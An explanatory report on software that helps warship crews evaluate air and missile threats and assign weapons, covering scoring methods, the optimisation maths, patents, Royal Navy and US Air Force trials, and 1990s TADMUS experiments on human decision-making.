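Suppose a tracked object is 20 km north and 3 km east of a stationary ship, flying due south at 0.3 km per second. Here r is (3, 20) and v is (0, −0.3), so r · v is −6 and |v|² is 0.09. The object will pass 3 km from the ship in about 67 seconds, but a turn of less than 9 degrees would point it straight at the ship. Because a small change of heading can matter more than the current passing distance, the software has to keep repeating the calculation.

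*A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes a threat index for defending sites on land against air attack. The index combines an object's intent, estimated from its heading, speed and altitude, with its capability, estimated from its type and weapons. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and the designers can change the weights. An object that is heading for a site and will reach it sooner gets a higher intent value, although course and speed alone do not establish intent.

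A simple rule-based score for a ship might work as follows.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The object is inbound | 30 |
| It can arrive within 90 seconds | 30 |
| It has sent no friendly IFF reply | 20 |
| It is flying faster than 250 metres per second | 20 |

An unidentified, silent aircraft that is 60 seconds away and inbound at 200 metres per second scores 80. Such a score is easy to trace and adjust. However, a friendly fighter returning at 300 metres per second with a valid reply also scores 80, so the designers would have to add a rule that a confirmed friendly identity overrides the total. A score of 80 also doesn't mean an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile.

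A probabilistic method estimates that chance directly. It starts with how common hostile objects are and updates the figure with each piece of evidence, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often hostile objects produce the evidence than harmless ones do. Suppose one in ten unidentified tracks is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 9. If an inbound course is four times as common among hostile objects, the odds become 4 to 9. If a missing reply is three times as common, they become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. If the ship then picks up a signal like a missile radar's, and such signals are 20 times as common among hostile objects, the odds rise to 240 to 9, a probability of 96%.

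In waters where only one track in a hundred is hostile, the same three pieces of evidence give a probability of 71%. The points score would be the same in both places. The main advantage of the probabilistic method is that it accounts for how common hostile tracks are, but it depends on numbers that may not be available for an enemy who has not attacked yet.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the object's true identity is known. An airliner with an electrical fault might answer neither the IFF query nor a radio call. Software that counts the two missing replies separately will make the airliner look more dangerous than it is. A more detailed model can include the electrical fault as a shared cause, but someone still has to estimate how often such faults happen.

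Neither kind of score determines which track to act on first. A track that is 57% likely to be hostile and could arrive in 30 seconds may need attention before one that is 96% likely to be hostile but ten minutes away.

### Matching weapons to threats

Weapon assignment has a standard mathematical form, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, trace back to work by Manne in 1958. In the simplest version the ship fires once, and the software looks for the assignment that will

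minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the value of threat i, meaning the harm it would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j stops it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j is assigned to threat i and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can be assigned to only one threat. The product is the chance that every weapon assigned to threat i fails, and the sum is the total harm the ship should expect.

Suppose threat A has a value of 10 and threat B a value of 6. Weapon 1 stops A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6. Weapon 2 stops A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the ship uses both weapons, it can assign them to the threats in four ways.

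| Assignment | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Weapon 2 at A, weapon 1 at B | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Both at A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Both at B | 10 | 6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.68 | 11.68 |

Sending weapon 1 at threat B and weapon 2 at threat A leaves an expected harm of 5.4. The more obvious choice, sending the best weapon at the biggest threat, leaves 6.2. The first assignment is better because weapon 1 is only slightly better than weapon 2 against A but twice as effective against B.

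The best choice depends on the estimates and on what the ship is trying to achieve. If weapon 1 stopped B with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the swap would leave an expected harm of 6.6, and the obvious choice would be better. If B's value were 2, firing both weapons at A and letting B through would give the lowest expected harm, 2.6. A captain who wanted the best chance of stopping both threats would still choose the swap, which has a 42% chance of doing so.

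The formula also has no term for the harm of shooting down an airliner. If the software gives a high value to a track whose identity is uncertain, and a weapon is to spare, the formula will always favour firing at that track. The crew therefore has to identify the track before the optimisation starts, or the designers have to add a penalty for hitting a harmless object.

Checking every way to assign weapons to threats soon becomes impractical. With 12 different weapons and 8 threats, each weapon has 8 possible targets, so there are 8^12, or about 69 billion, assignments. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 69 seconds, more than twice the 31-second window for the faster missile in the previous section. Two more weapons would raise that to 73 minutes. If the 12 weapons were identical interceptors, only the number sent at each threat would matter, which would leave 50,388 possibilities,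 but a ship usually has a mixture of missiles, guns and decoys.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Cleverer methods can skip most of the options, and Chen and colleagues cite work from 2025 that solves large one-shot problems exactly in seconds. But a ship may not have that long, and it has to solve the problem again whenever a track turns, a new threat appears or a weapon misses.

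Designers therefore often use fast approximations. A greedy rule makes the best available choice at each step without revisiting earlier ones. It takes almost no time, but in the example above it would give a total of 6.2. The software can then try swaps and keep any that lower the total. In this example, a single swap produces the best assignment. The software can also stop at any moment and recommend the best assignment it has found so far.

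Naeem and colleagues criticise greedy systems that deal with one target at a time. Their matching method instead offers each threat to the most suitable defended site and then to a weapon there. Each weapon can have one current target and one waiting. If both places are taken, the threat goes to the next best weapon. They accept that this takes more computation. The method also doesn't necessarily minimise the total harm. If the software ranked pairs in the example by the harm they prevent, it would again match weapon 1 with A.

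### Spreading shots over several rounds

A crew can also fire, see which threats survive and fire again. The best first shots then depend on what might happen afterwards. With eight threats, there are 256 possible sets of survivors after the first round, and a complete plan needs a response to each.

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues examined how close simple rules come to the best possible plan. In their model, all the threats are present from the start and may differ in how hard they are to stop. The defender fires the same number of interchangeable interceptors in every round, and each one hits or misses independently of the others. The defender learns which threats remain only at the end of the round. The goal may be to clear all the threats as quickly as possible, to maximise the chance of doing so by a deadline, or to minimise the number of interceptors wasted on threats that another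 interceptor has already stopped.

The simplest rule is to divide the interceptors as evenly as possible among the remaining threats. Chen and colleagues proved that this is the best plan for all three aims when the threats are equally hard to stop, or when the defender has at most two interceptors per round. In other cases, an uneven split can be better. In one of their examples, the defender has three rounds of three interceptors against three threats, and each interceptor fails with probability 0.9 against the first threat, 0.8 against the second and 0.1 against the third. The defender has the best chance of meeting the deadline if it first sends two interceptors at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which a single later shot will probably stop.

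Chen and colleagues then compared the rules with the exact optimum for two to seven threats and a deadline of two rounds. The even split was at most 15% worse than the optimum on average, whichever aim they used. Greedy rules that took account of how hard each threat was came within about 1% of the optimum for the aim they were designed for. These rules give every threat one interceptor if there are enough, then send each extra one where it helps most in the current round.

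Which assignment "helps most" depends on the aim. In another of their cases, four interceptors face two threats, and each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of failing against one threat and 0.4 against the other. Sending two at each threat gives a 43% chance of stopping both in the first round, compared with 39% for sending three at the harder threat and one at the easier. But the uneven split wastes slightly fewer interceptors. Software can't choose between the two splits until someone decides whether saving ammunition for the next attack is worth a small extra risk in this one.

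These figures are averages, and the greedy rule for survival can do arbitrarily worse than a plan that looks ahead when there are many easy threats and many that are nearly impossible to stop. The model also leaves out much of a real engagement, including new arrivals, weapons with different ranges and the shortage of illuminators. Within the model, though, a more elaborate optimiser can improve very little on a rule that is within 1% of the optimum. Better estimates of how hard each threat is to stop would probably help more, though a crew without them loses fairly little on average by splitting its fire evenly.

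### Why soft kill is harder to plan

The assignment formula suits decoys and jamming poorly, because their chance of success depends on timing, the wind and how the ship moves. Chaff, for example, is a cloud of metal strips that has to form inside the limited patch of sea covered by the radar in the missile's nose. The ship and the cloud then have to move apart so that the missile follows the cloud. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the cloud drifts 300 metres in 30 seconds, while a ship at 30 knots covers about 460 metres. They end up about 760 metres apart if they move in opposite directions, but only about 160 metres apart if they move in the same direction.

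A late launch leaves too little time for this separation, while a cloud launched too early may drift away or thin out before the missile arrives. The software therefore has to recommend a launch time and a course as well as a decoy. Unlike a weapon in the assignment formula, which affects one threat, a turn affects all of them. The course that suits a decoy against a missile from the north, for example, may expose the ship's broad side to a missile from the east or block a gun's line of fire.

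Countermeasures can also interfere with each other. Jamming may hide a decoy from the missile, chaff may clutter the ship's own radar, and an interceptor may miss a missile that swerves towards a decoy. Suppose a decoy works 60% of the time and a jammer 50%. If they were independent, at least one would work 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). But if the jamming makes the decoy less convincing, the two together might work only 55% of the time, worse than the decoy alone. Engineers have to test or simulate the combination to find out. They also have to consider where a diverted missile goes next, since the decoys that saved HMS *Ambuscade* diverted two missiles that then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

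The U.S. Navy's patent *Intelligently-automated defensive threat coordinator* describes a design for SideStep, software that would plan such responses together to defend against torpedoes. According to the patent, crews without it follow a fixed steering template or spoken orders, and use a stopwatch to time when a sailor should throw a countermeasure overboard. Reconstructions of exercises suggested that ships sometimes carried out the manoeuvre incorrectly, which probably put the countermeasure in the wrong place.

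SideStep first checks whether the object is inbound and likely to be a threat. If not, it dismisses the alert and stores the data for future machine learning. Otherwise it looks up the type of threat in a database, calculates the time to impact and gives the threat a low, medium or high lethality score. It then compares the ship's options, such as evading, using decoys or shooting back, and ranks them by the ship's chance of survival. Most of this is rule-based automation, with preplanned responses that the Navy can update, though the patent also covers a learned model for estimating lethality.

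The software can give different advice to ships in the same group. In one of the patent's examples, it advises ship A to evade and use countermeasures. Ship B can carry on because the torpedo will run out of fuel before reaching it, and ship C is advised to change course to stay out of range. Existing doctrine required every ship to evade independently, which disrupted operations such as flying from an aircraft carrier.

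SideStep might also recommend "selective attrition", in which one ship draws the torpedo away from a more valuable one. Naeem and colleagues draw a related distinction between minimising the value of surviving threats and maximising the value of surviving sites. A defender with the second aim may leave one site less protected to save another. Software can calculate this trade-off only after people have ranked the ships and their crews by value.

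Patent applicants have to present existing practice as a problem worth solving, and a patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system it describes. Even less is public about how American ships coordinate jamming and decoys against missiles. Outsiders can't tell from the Navy's specification for combat-system manuals whether software already plans the decoy, the launch time and the ship's course together, or officers coordinate them by voice.

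### Recommending, transmitting and executing

Recommending an option means showing it to a person, as the British trial programs Startle and Sycoiea do. Transmitting means sending the chosen option to a launcher, the steering system or another ship. Executing means firing the launcher or turning the ship. Designers can automate each of these steps separately. For example, the camera system for the five destroyers can share records of vessels with other ships, but sharing them gives it no control over those ships' weapons.

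SideStep can combine all three. On a single ship, an operator confirms or rejects the recommended response, and confirmation lets the software steer the ship, release decoys, change jamming modes or fire weapons. In a group, the officer in charge of defence against ships and submarines judges whether the alert is valid. Each ship's software has already prepared a response by then, and the officer's approval triggers a machine-to-machine order to carry out the responses. The officer may therefore approve the alert without having looked at what each ship is about to do. One claim in the patent also covers a version in which the software selects the response without a person.

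Johnson and colleagues note that functions with more decision risk often require a person's involvement. By that standard, a design could require more human involvement in firing a missile than in turning the ship, because an unnecessary turn can be reversed, unlike a missile strike on an airliner.

A correct order sent automatically to the launcher can be applied to the wrong target if two tracks have swapped labels since the software recommended it. The receiving system can guard against this by comparing the track's current position and identity with those in the order. An operator who hears the order over a headset and looks at the track before firing may also catch the mistake. A direct link to the launcher saves the seconds this takes but removes the operator's check.

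## How much faster than people is the software, and are its answers as good?

The software's speed advantage over people depends on whether timing ends when the software produces an option, when a person decides, or when the ship has stopped a real threat without hitting anything else. Even if the software produces options much faster, the whole engagement may be only slightly shorter.

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to work out which weapon to use and 6 more to check the choice and approve it. Software that recommends a weapon in 1 second does the first step ten times faster. The operator still needs 6 seconds to check and approve the recommendation, so the decision takes 7 seconds instead of 16, a little over twice as fast. If tracking takes 8 seconds, launch 3 and the interceptor's flight 15, the whole engagement takes 33 seconds instead of 42, a saving of 21%. Even an instantaneous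 recommendation would save only one more second. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as ten times faster, twice as fast or 21% quicker, depending on which steps it timed.

Wrong answers further reduce the time saved. If the operator rejects one recommendation in five and then does the work by hand, the average decision takes 7 + 0.2 × 16, or about 10 seconds. If the operator rejected more than 56% of recommendations, the software would slow the crew down. These figures assume that the operator notices every mistake. If the operator misses one, the ship may fire at the wrong object.

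Most publicly available figures measure the time taken to produce an option, and none seem to measure the time taken to reach a correct engagement at sea.

### The Royal Navy's trial of Startle and Sycoiea

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tried two decision aids on the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster* during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland. Startle, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives sailors alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea (System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment), made by CGI, evaluates the threats and recommends a weapon. It can do this for one ship or a group, according to Scott in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*. Both aids ran alongside the ships' existing radar and combat systems.

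In *Roke wins prestigious E&T Innovation Award for its STARTLE® AI system*, Ducat (2021), then Roke's chief marketing officer, dates the idea for Startle to 2007. In a press release about an earlier test contract, Roke (2016) described Startle's algorithms as imitating the human fear response to help operators prioritise potential threats. Ducat adds that Startle can direct sensors towards a possible threat to improve its assessment.

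The navy called both programs artificial intelligence and machine learning, but it's unclear from the public descriptions which parts learned from data. Sycoiea could be mostly an optimiser for the weapon-assignment formula in the previous section.

The crews used the programs against a live supersonic missile. The exercise included sea-skimming missiles that fly at twice the speed of sound, or about 0.68 km per second. With the antenna, missile height and interceptor assumed earlier, such a missile leaves a crew about 37 seconds to decide, so saving even five seconds would be useful.

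The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that Sycoiea lets a team identify missiles and advise on the best weapon "more quickly than even the most experienced operator". That claim is about the time taken to produce an option. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* goes further and claims that the AI "accelerates engagement timelines". Neither announcement gives any timings. The only evidence about human decisions is from Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used the software on *Lancaster* and told the Royal Navy that he identified missile threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". His account may well be accurate, but it comes from one enthusiastic user quoted in an official press release.

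The public accounts do not include how long the same crews took with and without the software, or over how many runs. They also omit how often Startle raised a false alarm or missed a threat, and how often experienced officers agreed with Sycoiea's choice of weapon. Outsiders would need these figures to judge the claims. It is also unclear from the accounts whether either ship fired on Sycoiea's advice. Scott reports that Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, used the exercise to evaluate the software's performance and collect live data for improving it, so Dstl probably has at least some of the missing figures.

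The exercise was also an easier test than combat because it removed much of the work of identification. A crew on a missile range expects a missile, and the organisers presumably keep airliners away. Dstl's programme manager, Alasdair Gilchrist, told the navy that getting the AI onto the ships was itself "a massive achievement". The trial seems to have shown that new software could run on a warship and that sailors would use it.

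### What became of the two programs

*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes a Dstl laboratory project that connected Sycoiea to about ten other programs on a simulated warship. These handled tasks such as navigation, engine management and predicting the enemy's next move. Dstl's military advisers played the captain and other officers in a scenario about an enemy blockade. The team set the scenario in the English Channel because it had good data for those waters.

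One of the programs, CIAO, arbitrated between conflicting recommendations from other programs, such as those from Sycoiea and the navigation software. The evaluations focused on whether the officers could use the system, and the officers had little practice with it beforehand, so the project is a poor guide to how fast a trained crew would be.

The last clear public mention of Startle is the innovation award that Ducat announced in December 2021. *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (ASDNews, January 2025) reported on RECODE, a project with BAE Systems to upgrade the navy's combat management system. The system's tools include threat evaluation and weapon assignment, so RECODE could have absorbed work from Sycoiea, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

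Later that year, Livsey (2025) wrote in *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review for the British journal *Naval Review*, that operations rooms were still fundamentally like those of the 1980s. They had data links, some automatic tracking and computer-based threat evaluation, but people still combined most of the other information themselves. As of October 2026, neither the navy nor its suppliers seem to have announced that either program had entered regular service.

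### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The closest public comparison of human and machine planning times comes from three experiments the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from several companies and the Air Force built planning tools, mostly in about two weeks, and military personnel tried them in simulated operations.

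| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend actions, from striking a target to refuelling aircraft | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Write a course of action, with routes, timing and supporting forces |
| People's time | No figure | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
| Time with software | "Seven-fold" faster decisions | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under one minute |
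| Quality | Software errors "on par" with people's | Software errors similar to people's; 70% of one tool's recommendations valid | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, 48% of people's |

DASH-1 came closest to measuring human decisions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the tools' recommendations had to meet constraints such as the rules of engagement and time limits. A staff of Americans and Canadians first worked through a scenario in the usual way, then did a similar one with the tools. With the tools they handled twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, Breaking Defense reported in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

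The staff always used the tools second, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Having half the staff start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools. Decisions sped up seven-fold, but the number of problems dealt with only doubled. Either the scenario ran out of problems or other parts of the staff's work limited how many they could handle.

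For DASH-2, six companies and an Air Force team each built a tool for matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group behind the experiments, gave reporters the times in the table. People took 16 minutes and the software took 8 seconds, so the software was 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400 times because it compares the time per plan. The software produced ten options, or 1.25 a second, while people produced three, or one every 5.3 minutes. The seven extra options are useful only if someone wants them.

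Other officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the same group, described the recommendations as "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A participant told DefenseScoop that the process without AI took about 10 minutes, not 16. Ohlund also claimed a thirty-fold increase in the number of solutions, while Claude's figures, ten solutions against three, give an increase of just over three-fold. These differences may reflect different tools or ways of counting, but the public accounts don't explain them.

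Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, which is longer than people took to write three solutions of their own. The tools ranked their solutions so that nobody had to read them all, but the operator then depends on the software to rank the solutions as well as generate them.

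Some of the machine plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from its seeker. Someone who knows the weapon and the forecast can spot this mistake, but it is much less obvious than a nonsensical order. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He expected the software to improve, because two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks.

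Officials still described the software's accuracy as similar to people's. Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* also presents the higher figure as an estimate. Claude's warning is consistent with the claim of similar accuracy if people's plans failed about as often as the software's.

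Suppose that 70% of the software's plans are workable and that an operator needs a minute to check each one. The operator works down the list and stops at the first workable plan, which takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, checks on average. Including the software's 8 seconds, the total is about 94 seconds. With checking, the process is therefore about ten times faster than 16 minutes, which is a large gain but far less than 400 times.

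### Is 97% against 48% a fair comparison?

DASH-3 has the most impressive result for quality. The figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They compare the best tool with typical human performance, although seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force. Without the other tools' scores, readers can't tell whether an average tool also did better than people. Neither Henley nor the press coverage explains who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

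Ohlund described the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved space, electronic warfare and other fields. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. Their 48% therefore reflects how people do outside their training, and specialists would probably do better on a familiar problem.

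Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including data on missiles and jammers, but the company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance for its software. The "under one minute" does not include the time this took. Such preparation is reasonable if a staff can do it before an operation, as an Aegis crew does when it writes doctrine statements before a deployment, but it helps less when the important information arrives during the attack.

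The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The error that Claude described after DASH-2 was a failure to allow for cloud, so a test with limited weather provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed that kind of mistake. Ohlund's team did not observe any hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

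One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Somebody has to finish the plan, so a human decision takes longer than the software's output. Writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Why the results transfer only partly to a ship

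DASH-3 included one naval problem, protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel, and DASH-2 let planners use destroyers' weapons. But planning how to protect a ship over the next hour is very different from defending one against a missile that has just appeared.

A destroyer's crew never has 16 minutes to match a weapon to a missile, and Aegis already suggests pairings. The useful comparison would be between new shipboard software and a trained crew using its current rule-based automation, and most of the gain over unaided planners would then disappear. Even 8 seconds is about a quarter of the 31-second window for the faster missile in the earlier example.

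The task in DASH-2 also began after someone had identified the target. Choosing a weapon faster would have made little difference to the crew of USS *Thomas Hudner*, who seem to have spent most of their time working out what a drone was doing.

An air planner can throw away a bad plan and take the next one on the list, but a crew with 20 seconds may not have time to ask whether the recommended weapon suits the weather. But a ship has far fewer weapons to choose from than a whole air force. Developers can put each weapon's limits into the software and test it for months instead of two weeks, so a shipboard tool could well make fewer mistakes than the DASH tools.

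People in DASH-3 often became overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software kept track of everything. This result is the most likely to carry over to naval combat, because a watch team following many tracks at once faces a similar problem. Laboratory studies of people using decision aids can address more directly whether such software helps a crew decide better.

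### A simulated frigate against attack boats

*Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025) went further along the kill chain and simulated a naval battle in which AI agents controlled every vessel. The Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University, a German armed forces university in Hamburg, published the study.

In the main scenario, as Livsey describes it, a "blue" frigate escorts a tanker past "red" fast attack craft that try to intercept it. The attack craft carry various weapons. The frigate has a 76-millimetre gun, which seems ineffective, and either two or four short-range defensive guns. The team ran the scenario many times and let the agents learn from earlier runs.

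Both sides improved. The red agents no longer all chased the same target, a problem Livsey describes as standard with such software. The blue frigate learned to manoeuvre aggressively, and its short-range guns concentrated on the more dangerous attackers. The authors concluded that coordination by AI has military value beyond that of added firepower. Livsey takes this conclusion seriously but finds the results more equivocal than the authors do.

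His main objection is that the opponents were poor. The red craft approached without much regard for the range of their own weapons, and one that carried missiles with a 150-mile range came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. The frigate seems to have had no missiles, and he thinks competent attackers would certainly have beaten it. He also thinks most of the runs he saw in the study's diagrams would have earned a student warfare officer "a firm fail". This weakens the evidence about coordination, because tactics that work against attackers who don't use their main advantage may fail against better ones.

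Livsey also couldn't tell what rules of engagement applied. The agents seemed to decide for themselves when to open fire. Shooting first gave them an advantage, and the simulation didn't account for the political consequences. An agent that learns from such a simulation will therefore tend to shoot early, but a real captain who did that in the Strait of Hormuz might start a war.

As far as Livsey's account goes, the study compares versions of the simulation, such as early runs with later ones or two guns with four. These comparisons don't show how the agents would do against a human crew, and Livsey stresses that the AI is not yet doing better than people. He is more impressed that it can do something roughly comparable at all, and he expects faster computers, better models and millions more runs to improve it.

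The authors have some commercial interest in that prospect. Brandlhuber is chief technology officer of 21strategies (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, *Erfolg braucht Taktik*), and Dzaack works for the naval electronics company Atlas Elektronik. Dzaack also appears in *thyssenkrupp Marine Systems leads GhostPlay@SEA project to advance AI tactics* (Defence Industry Europe), an article on a further project that aims to move tactics from simulation onto real equipment. Trials on real equipment would expose the agents to false tracks and delays, which a simulation can easily leave out.

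### Recommendations from headquarters ashore

The US Navy also plans to use AI in its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that collect information from many sources and direct naval forces across a region. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, said that AI in these centers would anticipate an enemy's actions and recommend the best courses of action to commanders. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, reports that the recommendations are to come in near real time. Vernazza gave no timings or error rates.

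The DASH results apply much better to a headquarters than to a ship under attack. Headquarters staff may spend hours deciding where to send ships or how to share out a limited stock of missiles. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, the staff can spend some of the other 18 checking the forecast, the fuel and the assumptions about the enemy. They could quite easily catch an error that a destroyer's crew would have no time to find. The risk is that commanders use the time saved to demand more plans instead of better-checked ones.

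But headquarters work and ship defence may not stay separate. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) describes the Integrated Combat System, common software that would let a group of ships agree on a course of action based on their positions and remaining weapons. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, wanted a decision-maker in an operations center or on a cruiser to be able to pair any sensor with any weapon. He called it a concept at the time. If the Navy builds it, a recommendation from ashore could become an order to fire much faster than headquarters staff are used to.

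According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), drones launched from the USS *Cooperstown*, a small warship, sank the retired frigate USS *Simpson* in the Atlantic during an exercise in autumn 2025, and Maritime Operations Centers ashore coordinated the attack instead of the *Cooperstown*'s crew. The exercise showed that a headquarters can direct such a strike, but it put little time pressure on anyone because an abandoned ship doesn't move, shoot back or need identifying. No naval trial since then appears to have produced public timings for people and software on the same defensive task.

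## Do people decide better when a machine recommends?

Simulators are the best place to test this, because researchers know what every track really is and can put crews through the same attack with and without a decision aid. The experiments closest to the decisions a warship's crew makes come from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme the US Navy ran in the 1990s. The Navy started it after USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a congressional investigation suggested that stress may have played a part.

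### The TADMUS display

The researchers first studied how experienced officers coped with their existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first judgement of a track whatever it did afterwards. Most of these are memory failures, which software can make up for without giving advice.

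The officers rarely compared several options. When they judged a situation, they used 87% of the information they handled to match the situation with something they had seen before, and 12% to build a story that explained something unfamiliar. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising which standard tactic the rules of engagement called for.

The designers therefore built a display for the captain and the tactical action officer that made recognition easier. One panel plotted the selected track's height and distance over time, and the range of its weapons and the ship's own. Another put the planned responses on a timeline and marked the best moment for each. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the track, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. The display also ranked the most urgent tracks.

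The TADMUS designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to people. The display ranked tracks and showed planned responses as reminders, but it gave officers no instruction to fire. TADMUS is therefore better evidence about the effects of presenting information well than about the effects of machine advice.

Eight teams of expert Navy officers tried an early version in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks in a short time. They had the new display beside the usual screens in two scenarios and only the usual screens in the other two. The order varied between teams, so practice can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the Air Force's first DASH experiment.

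At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams with the new display were also significantly more likely to take the required defensive actions against imminent threats in time. They didn't warn or illuminate more tracks, which is encouraging because either step can provoke a harmless aircraft.

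Officers rated the display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. They thought the panel with the evidence for and against would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results include no count of such attacks. The researchers also couldn't test the panels separately. The panel closest to a machine's own judgement used coloured squares to show how well a track fitted the template of a known threat. The officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

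### Slower but better?

The last TADMUS experiment added training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes how 96 Navy officers, students on an officer course with an average of 9.6 years' service, worked in 16 teams of six. Each team played the air-defence watch of one ship through four half-hour scenarios in the Persian Gulf. In eight teams, the captain and the tactical action officer had the TADMUS display, and everyone received extra training in decision-making and teamwork. The other eight teams had neither the display nor the extra training.

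Raters who didn't know which teams had the display judged whether each team took the right actions and whether it took them on time. The officers rated their own workload. The researchers then combined the two in an efficiency score:

efficiency = (performance − workload) / √2

Performance and workload are both expressed in standard deviations from the average. A team that performs one standard deviation above average under average workload scores 0.71, and so does a team with average performance and a workload one standard deviation below average. The score therefore can't distinguish better performance from lower workload, although comparing the two parts separately can.

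| Average efficiency score | Teams with display and training | Teams with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
| The other four members | −0.049 | 0.081 |
| Detecting and sorting tracks | 0.035 | −0.076 |
| Planning and carrying out the response | 0.115 | −0.158 |
| Correct actions taken on time | 0.012 | −0.054 |
| Correct actions taken late | 0.138 | −0.180 |

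All six members of a team share one performance score, so the difference between the first two rows comes entirely from workload. Multiplying that difference by √2 shows that the two senior officers reported a workload about 0.56 standard deviations higher than their teammates' in the unaided teams and about 0.35 lower in the aided teams. The package evidently reduced the workload of the people who decide whether to fire.

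In the remaining rows, each team's workload is the same whichever actions the raters scored, so differences between those rows come from performance. The aided teams had a larger advantage in planning and carrying out the response than in detection, and a larger advantage in late actions than in timely ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the aided teams took more time but did better.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about workload. The difference between late and timely actions was not statistically significant, and the analysis counted the two halves of each team as separate cases, so 16 teams were treated as 32. The researchers also couldn't assign teams to the two conditions at random. Johnston, Paris and Smith had predicted in their earlier plan for the experiment, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, that the aided teams would be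 more accurate and more timely, but the scores for timely actions turned out about equal.

A correct but late action can still be valuable when an unidentified aircraft is circling and the captain has time to wait, but it may be worthless against the faster missile in the earlier example, which leaves 31 seconds in total.

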